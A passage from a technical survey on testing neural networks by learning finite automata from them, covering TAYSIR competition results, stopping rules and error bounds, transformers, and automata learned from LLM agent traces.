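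| Length | Misclassified strings | Share of all strings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.39% |
| 20 | 5,722 | 0.55% |
| 50 | about 530 billion | 0.05% |

As strings get longer, the number of errors grows but their share falls, because most long random strings contain an earlier violation and the network correctly rejects them. The network is 99.95% accurate on random strings of 50 symbols, but it is always wrong on strings of the form 1ⁿ0 with n odd and at least 7.

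The yes/no track of TAYSIR, the 2023 extraction competition, shows the same distinction in networks that other researchers had trained. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, who organised it, published each network's source of training data and its accuracy. The models in this table come from the winning entry by Muškardin and colleagues, and the last column shows how often each one disagreed with its network on the hidden test set:

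| Network | Training data | Network's accuracy | States in the model | Disagreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular language, 4 symbols | 99.8% | 7,708 | 7.5% |
| 2 | Regular language, 16 symbols | 99.8% | 8 | 0% |
| 4 | Same language as network 2 | 99.9% | 5 | 0% |
| 6 | Regular language, 64 symbols | 99.7% | 18 | 0.002% |
| 8 | Protein sequences | 73.0% | not reported | 32.7% |
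| 11 | Protein sequences | 59.8% | about 500 | 0.8% |

Some of these error rates differ from the winning entry's figures, which the earlier comparison of model sizes used. For network 1, the winning entry gives 0.12% for a model with 200 states and 0.075% for the one with 7,708. The organisers list 0.07503 for the larger model, in a table where guessing scores about 0.5, so the figure is a fraction and the error is 7.5%. The smaller model's error is then presumably 12%. A competing entry, *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023), confirms the scale, as it defines the error as a fraction and reports 0.0844 for the same network. For network 6, the winning entry gives 0.0002%, but the organisers' figure corresponds to 0.002%, or two strings in what appears to be a test set of 100,000.

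The 7,708-state model of network 1 is poor, with an error rate of 7.5%, even though it classified all 10,000 known validation strings correctly. That perfect score means little, because Muškardin and colleagues had included those strings in the equivalence tests, so any string the model misclassified would have become a counterexample. The network agrees with its training language on 99.8% of test strings. If the organisers used the same test strings for both measurements, an automaton for the training language would model the network with far fewer errors than the 7,708-state model. It would also be much smaller, since no language in the benchmark needs more than 613 states.

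Network 6 is the opposite case. An 18-state model disagreed with it on only two test strings, yet stronger testing found many counterexamples and made the model grow substantially. Mayr and colleagues submitted a two-state model, which disagreed on one string. The difference between one and two errors is too small to rank the models. The two-state model must be wrong on some strings, because the 18-state model shows that the network has at least 18 distinguishable states, but the test set contains almost none of those strings.

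If the organisers measured the network's 99.7% accuracy on the same strings, the network misclassified about 300 of them, and the two-state model reproduced nearly all of those errors. In that case, the two-state model already includes the network's most frequent errors, and the counterexamples from stronger testing are much rarer ones. A tester who counted only counterexamples would miss the frequent errors, but comparing the two-state model with the training-language automaton would reveal them.

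Networks 2 and 4 learnt from the same data, but their models have eight and five states respectively. Each model agreed with its network on every test string. Minimal automata of different sizes recognise different languages, so at least one of the networks did not learn the training language, even though it follows a simple, consistent rule.

Network 8 classifies proteins as enzymes or other proteins, and no participant found a useful model of it. Mayr and colleagues tried several sampling methods, but their models became larger and less accurate the longer learning ran, so they submitted one that always answers "False". It was wrong on 32.7% of the test strings. The winning model's error rate was only 0.0002 lower, a difference of one string if the test set had about 4,800. Network 11 had the same kind of training data, but the winning model disagreed with it on only 0.8% of strings, so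 such data do not always rule out a simple structure. Network 11 was also much less accurate at its task, and may have been easier to model because it had learnt less.

### When no training language is known

Without a training language, a counterexample still shows that the hypothesis is wrong, but the string alone doesn't show whether the network's answer is a mistake. The number of tests needed to find the counterexample is a weak clue. In Muškardin's experiments, hypothesis errors usually took several hundred tests to find, and the first network error took up to 7,000. If a small hypothesis passes thousands of tests and then grows suddenly, the small version may have been the rule that the training data followed.

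Such guesses proved unreliable in TAYSIR, where participants did not know the training languages until the organisers published them later. Muškardin and colleagues correctly guessed from the model's sudden growth that network 6 had been trained on a regular language. But given the network's accuracy, the small model they found before that growth probably didn't describe the training language. For network 1, they took the model's thousands of states as a sign that the network might behave like a context-free language, but its training language was regular.

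A partial specification is more reliable. Khmelnitsky and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises valid XML documents. The full set of valid documents is not a regular language, but an automaton can check that every opening tag is eventually followed by a matching closing tag. If the network accepts a string that breaks this rule, it has made an error. A string that satisfies the rule may still be invalid, so to find strings that the network wrongly rejects, the tester needs a second automaton that describes strings the network must accept. In the contact-tracing experiment, the specification ignored meeting times, so it could reveal invented contacts but not contacts in the wrong order.

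If there is no specification either, a second network trained on the same data can help find errors. The tester learns an automaton from each network, searches for strings on which the automata differ, and runs those strings on both networks. When the networks disagree on a string, one of them must be wrong, and a person can often tell which if the string is short. With networks 2 and 4 from TAYSIR, the search would involve at most 40 pairs of states. This method would not reveal an error that both networks share.

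## Budget, stopping rules and larger models

Learning normally ends when the equivalence oracle finds no more counterexamples. With some networks this never happens, and with large ones the tester may run out of time or money first. The tester then has to stop the learner and work out what they can still learn about the network from the last hypothesis.

### Why the loop may never end

L* rests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, as *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains. Two strings are equivalent for a language if adding the same continuation to both always puts both results in the language or both outside it. The theorem states that a language is regular if and only if this relation has finitely many classes, in which case the minimal automaton has one state for each class. Every counterexample leads the learner to at least one new class, and if there are infinitely many classes,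 another counterexample always exists.

Suppose a network has learnt balanced parentheses of any depth. The strings (, (( and ((( belong to different classes, because adding ) balances only the first and adding )) balances only the second. An automaton that tracks nesting to depth d needs d + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to d and a trap state. It wrongly rejects balanced strings with d + 1 levels. Once the learner corrects this, the new automaton still fails at d + 2 levels.

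Any recurrent network on a real computer is regular, and so is a transformer with a maximum input length, but the number of classes can be so large that this makes no practical difference.

The loop can also end even if the network's language is not regular, because the oracle may miss the remaining counterexamples. For example, random words rarely contain deep nesting.

Sometimes a different kind of model solves the problem. Da Silva and Yovine learn tree automata, which read a string together with its nesting structure, so two states are enough for balanced brackets at any depth.

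### What each stopping rule leaves

Whenever the tester stops, the size of an L* hypothesis remains a lower bound on the network's number of states. The other claims depend on the stopping rule:

| Reason for stopping | What the tester can still claim |
|---|---|
| The oracle finished without a counterexample | Whatever the oracle guarantees, such as a PAC bound |
| Limit on rounds or states | Only the minimum number of states |
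| Limit on time | The same, but the result also depends on the computer and the software |
| No more counterexamples among inputs of up to L symbols | The oracle's guarantee, for those lengths only |
| No more counterexamples in a chosen part of the input space | The oracle's guarantee, for that part only |

A limit on rounds does not always keep the model small. In the TAYSIR track with numerical outputs, Muškardin and colleagues stopped learning on two networks after 200 rounds and obtained models with 318 and 1,412 states. A tester who wants a model small enough to read should therefore limit the number of states directly.

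Models learned under such limits can still be accurate. Muškardin and colleagues limited the number of rounds for three networks in the yes/no track and report error rates of 0.007%, 0.014% and 0.007%. These figures are probably fractions, like the one they give for network 1, which would make the errors 0.7%, 1.4% and 0.7%. The evidence for this accuracy comes from the hidden test set, not the stopping rule.

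Limiting the length of the tests guarantees that the loop ends, provided the learner uses only suffixes of counterexamples as new columns. If no test has more than L symbols, every new suffix has fewer than L. There are finitely many such suffixes, so the number of different rows, and hence of states, is also finite. But with two symbols and L = 20 there are over a million possible columns, so the tester will usually need another limit.

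If the tester runs every string up to length L instead of a sample, the claim becomes exact for those lengths. With a two-symbol alphabet and L = 20, this takes about 2.1 million runs. With a 28-symbol alphabet, the same number of runs covers all strings only up to length four.

Restricting learning to part of the input space can make it much easier, but it can also hide most of the network's errors. If the learner queries the network only on balanced strings, it can return a perfect model of the network's behaviour on them while the network accepts thousands of unbalanced strings. The transformer that da Silva and Yovine tested, described below, behaved this way.

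Adding states can make a model less accurate, so when a limit interrupts learning, an earlier hypothesis may be better than the newest one. The tester can save every hypothesis, compare them on a random sample and keep the one with the fewest errors.

Systems with random outputs need a different stopping rule because the learner has to repeat each query to estimate probabilities. Muškardin stops such a learner when further sampling no longer reduces the ambiguity of its observation table. Learning a simulated grid world with 72 states took 113,690 runs on average. The learned models' estimates of four test probabilities were within 0.01 of the true values, but Muškardin could check this only because he knew the true model. Meeting the stopping rule shows only that more sampling has stopped changing the table much.

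### A closing check on fresh inputs

Regardless of why learning stopped, the tester can measure how often the final hypothesis is wrong by freezing it, choosing the input distribution that matters and testing on a new random sample from that distribution. By the same calculation as for the PAC oracle, a hypothesis with an error rate of 0.03% passes 10,000 independent tests only 5% of the time. If all 10,000 tests pass, the error rate on that distribution is therefore below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

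Freezing the hypothesis lets the closing check use fewer tests than a PAC oracle. With ε = 0.0003 and δ = 0.05, the PAC formula requires about 33,000 tests in round 10 because it divides the risk among all possible rounds. The closing check needs only 10,000 because it tests one hypothesis once.

The check is still useful if some tests fail. These are the upper bounds on the error rate at 95% confidence:

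| Failures in 10,000 tests | Error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.047% |
| 3 | 0.078% |
| 10 | 0.170% |

The bounds apply only to the frozen hypothesis, so a revised one needs a new sample. Revising and sampling again until a sample passes weakens the guarantee. If ten hypotheses in a row have an error above 0.03%, the chance that at least one of them passes can reach 40%. A tester who plans to repeat the check should divide the risk among the rounds, as the PAC formula does.

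The distribution from which test strings are drawn matters as much as the number of tests. For the network that treats long runs of 1s as even, no sample of strings of up to seven symbols would reveal an error, however large the sample. Sampling different lengths separately shows where the hypothesis starts to fail.

A guided run of 10,000 tests without a failure bounds the error only on the inputs that the guided method would generate, so it does not support the same claim. For example, guided tests with walks of 20 symbols would never produce the 100-symbol strings on which the Parity transformers failed. A closing sample of such strings would reveal the problem almost immediately.

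Guided tests, however, can find errors that are too rare for the closing check. If the test counts from Muškardin's Tomita 3 runs reflect the true rates, the five-state hypothesis would pass 10,000 random tests about 74% of the time, but 10,000 guided tests less than 0.1% of the time. The bound from the random check would still be correct, because the hypothesis's error rate of 0.003% is below the bound of 0.03%. It is therefore best to run guided tests during learning and the random check at the end, and to report the two results separately.

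### What to report

"No counterexample found" means little unless the reader knows how the tester searched. A report should include at least these details:

| Detail | Examples | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | W-method, random-W, transition-focus, random words | Determines which guarantee applies, if any |
| Parameters | k; n and r; n, L and p; ε and δ | Two random-W runs with different r can give opposite results |
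| Tests run | Total and last round, without duplicates | Only tests on the final hypothesis count as evidence for it |
| Lengths | Range of test lengths and of training lengths | Shows whether the tests went beyond the training data |
| Inputs and outputs | Alphabet, mapper, threshold | Differences that the mapper removes remain untested |
| Seed and repetitions | Seed 42, 20 runs | Allows others to repeat the run and shows how much results vary |
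| Stopping reason | Oracle finished, limit of 500 seconds | A time limit may leave a hypothesis that the oracle has already refuted |

If the tester has run a complete suite, the report should also state the suite's "fault domain", as Kruger and colleagues call it. This is a set of systems, such as all those with at most 15 states, within which the suite detects every system that differs from the hypothesis.

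Da Silva and Yovine follow much of this practice. For their transformer, they give the seed, ε, δ, the maximum tree depth and the sample size, and explain that they reduced the settings because each run of the network took a lot of computation. Muškardin's comparison omits the walk length of the guided tests.

### How the cost grows with the alphabet

L* tries every symbol from every state, so it runs the network at least once for each transition. In the worst case, even efficient learners need on the order of kn² queries for k symbols and n states, plus the queries needed to process counterexamples.

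| Symbols | Transitions, 5 states | Transitions, 100 states | Sequences of two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 4 |
| 28 | 140 | 2,800 | 784 |
| 64 | 320 | 6,400 | 4,096 |
| 50,000 | 250,000 | 5 million | 2.5 billion |

The last row represents a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments it reads as single symbols. For 100 states at 1,000 runs per second, one query per transition takes under an hour and a half, and learning with kn² = 500 million queries takes nearly six days. Both estimates hold only if a small automaton fits the model, which is unlikely for a language model trained on ordinary text.

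Finding counterexamples is a bigger problem. For a five-state hypothesis with three suffixes, a W-method suite with k = 1 has about 37.5 billion tests. The random-W method lets the tester choose the number of tests, but if only one two-token sequence reveals the error, a random pair has a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of matching it. Finding it with 95% probability takes about 7.5 billion tests from the right state, or 87 days at 1,000 tests per second.

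Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that, in the worst case, any black-box verifier may have to query a fixed fraction of all sequences up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion sequences of just three tokens. They conclude that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs that a finite abstraction can represent.

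The tester can create a small input alphabet by grouping tokens with a mapper or by allowing only a few dozen tokens. Either choice makes learning feasible, but the tests won't cover differences between tokens in the same group or behavior on omitted tokens.

### Transformers

Published experiments have used far smaller vocabularies. According to Eyraud and colleagues, the largest alphabets in the TAYSIR competition had about 64 symbols. Two of the competition's networks were transformers, and Muškardin and colleagues applied their guided method to both.

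| | Yes/no track, network 7 | Numerical track, network 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Artificial regular language | Natural-language data |
| Symbols | 64 | 33 |
| Transformer blocks | 1 | 8 |
| Size of each internal vector | 12 | 256 |
| States in the learned model | 2 | 1,412, after 200 rounds |

Network 10 is the closest example of guided testing on a language model, though it is tiny by current standards. The learned model predicted the network's outputs with a mean squared error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. If the outputs are probabilities of whole sequences, most of them are close to zero, so a model that always predicts almost zero could also have a low error. The result also does not show whether the loop would have ended without the 200-round limit.

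Each query also takes more computation on a larger network. By the organisers' approximate formula, a 20-symbol input takes about 1,900 times as many operations on network 10 as on network 7. For long inputs, the number of operations in a transformer grows with the square of the length, so long random walks require a lot of computation.

Da Silva and Yovine tested a transformer trained on balanced strings of a single kind of bracket. Their PAC oracle draws random test trees from a fixed distribution and doesn't use the hypothesis to choose them. They set ε = δ = 0.05, compared with 0.005 for simpler targets, which reduces the first equivalence query from 1,199 trees to 74 but allows an error ten times as large.

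The comparison covers two ways of answering the learner's queries. The older method, called gated, automatically answers "reject" for every unbalanced string. The new method, called hybrid, runs the network on these strings and gives the learner the network's answer.

| | Gated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 136 | 13,594 |
| States in the tree automaton | 2 | 53 |
| Unbalanced strings tried on the network | 78 | 12,001 |
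| Unbalanced strings the network accepted | 33 | 9,535 |

In the gated run, a separate detector recorded the transformer's answers on unbalanced strings, but the learner never received them. The transformer accepted many strings with too many opening or closing brackets, yet the gated learner returned exactly the grammar of balanced brackets, which wrongly suggests that the transformer had learnt its task. The same procedure tried 24,228 badly nested strings on 15 languages that contain only properly nested strings, and the targets accepted none, so the procedure itself does not create such errors.

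Da Silva and Yovine also tried a causal version of the transformer, which processes each symbol without access to later ones. This network rejected every non-empty string in their sample, and the learner returned a one-state automaton. The automaton matched the network's answers on the sample, although the network had failed to learn the language.

Agarwal and colleagues' work is theoretical, and they have not run their method on a real transformer. They start with a single attention layer, which combines information from earlier tokens by computing a weighted average. A recurrent network can compute the same average by keeping a running numerator and denominator, but the weights depend on the last token. Without knowing this token in advance, the network would have to keep separate running sums for every possible last token, or start again for each one.

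The method approximates a recurrent network by a weighted automaton, whose transitions carry numbers. It fills a table, much like the observation table of L*, with the network's output on every prefix followed by every suffix. L* counts the different rows to find the number of states, whereas this method uses the table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows. With 50,000 tokens and prefixes and suffixes of up to two tokens, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues call this exponential growth the main obstacle.

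They also propose a test of whether a language model generates text with nearly the same probabilities as a known weighted automaton. The test uses random samples of the model's output, so the automaton does not guide the search for inputs. The stated guarantee is that the test accepts if the difference between the two distributions is below ε and rejects if it is above ε. This is too strong, because no finite sample can reliably separate a difference just below ε from one just above. The finite test it relies on distinguishes only differences below ε/3 from differences above ε.

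### Language models and agents

No published work appears to apply guided conformance testing to a large language model. Some studies use a formal model to test one, but the formal model describes the task rather than the language model.

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) asked language models questions about how a decision-making program behaves. The program acts in a known environment with random outcomes, so a model checker can calculate the correct answers. Across seven environments, a reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-sized model passed 70%, and a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing. Prioritised tests were significantly harder than randomly selected ones. This supports choosing tests deliberately, but it doesn't show whether an automaton learned from a language model would help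 find that model's errors.

*Beyond Memorization* (2026) checks automata that language models write in answer to a task. A program compares each automaton with a regular expression for the correct language, using all strings up to a fixed length and a random sample of longer ones. To determine whether the two are equivalent, the program could instead convert the regular expression into an automaton with m states and compare it directly with the n-state answer, or test every string of up to n + m − 2 symbols. The paper's warning that finite testing alone cannot establish equivalence is therefore true of a black box, but not of this comparison.

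Automata for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, are mostly learned from recorded runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) labels each step of a run with an activity such as "search" or "edit", then creates one state for each activity, plus a start state. On 12 datasets with 6 to 42 activities each, this produced automata with 7 to 43 states.

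These machines could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in runs held back from learning, so nearly every pair of consecutive activities had already occurred in the runs used for learning. But each state records only the last activity, so the machine cannot represent a rule that depends on earlier ones. Whether a machine could follow a run also barely predicted whether the agent had succeeded. Cho and colleagues did not run guided tests or query the agents. They calculate that 693 independent runs are enough to observe all 51 transitions of one machine with 95% confidence if each occurs in at least 1% of runs, but rarer behaviour may never appear in the data.

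*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) deals with a much larger vocabulary, the commands and replies of an agent that looks for security weaknesses in computers. A language model groups these into a small set of categories, and a passive learner builds a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition. *ATLAS* again uses no equivalence tests. In the chain learned from 20 runs for one computer, every observed path appears to end in success. By the same calculation as in the closing check, 20 successes in 20 independent runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

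*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) uses the learned model as a specification. The method merges 2 to 10 successful runs and treats a step as essential if every path through the merged graph includes it. It then checks whether new runs contain the essential steps in order. In a small artificial case study, it learned from three runs and correctly classified the other 25. But a step that occurs in 80% of correct runs has a 51% chance of appearing in all three examples, and the method could then reject correct runs that lack it. The method generates no tests to find such mistakes in the learned model.

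Guided testing looks impractical for agents despite the small alphabets in these studies. Many of the symbols are the agent's own actions, which a tester can't choose. The tester controls only the user's messages and the tools' replies, so the learner would need an alphabet made from those. Even with k = 42 such inputs and n = 43 states, kn² comes to about 78,000 runs. At one minute each, they would take 54 days, not counting repeats to account for the agent's randomness.
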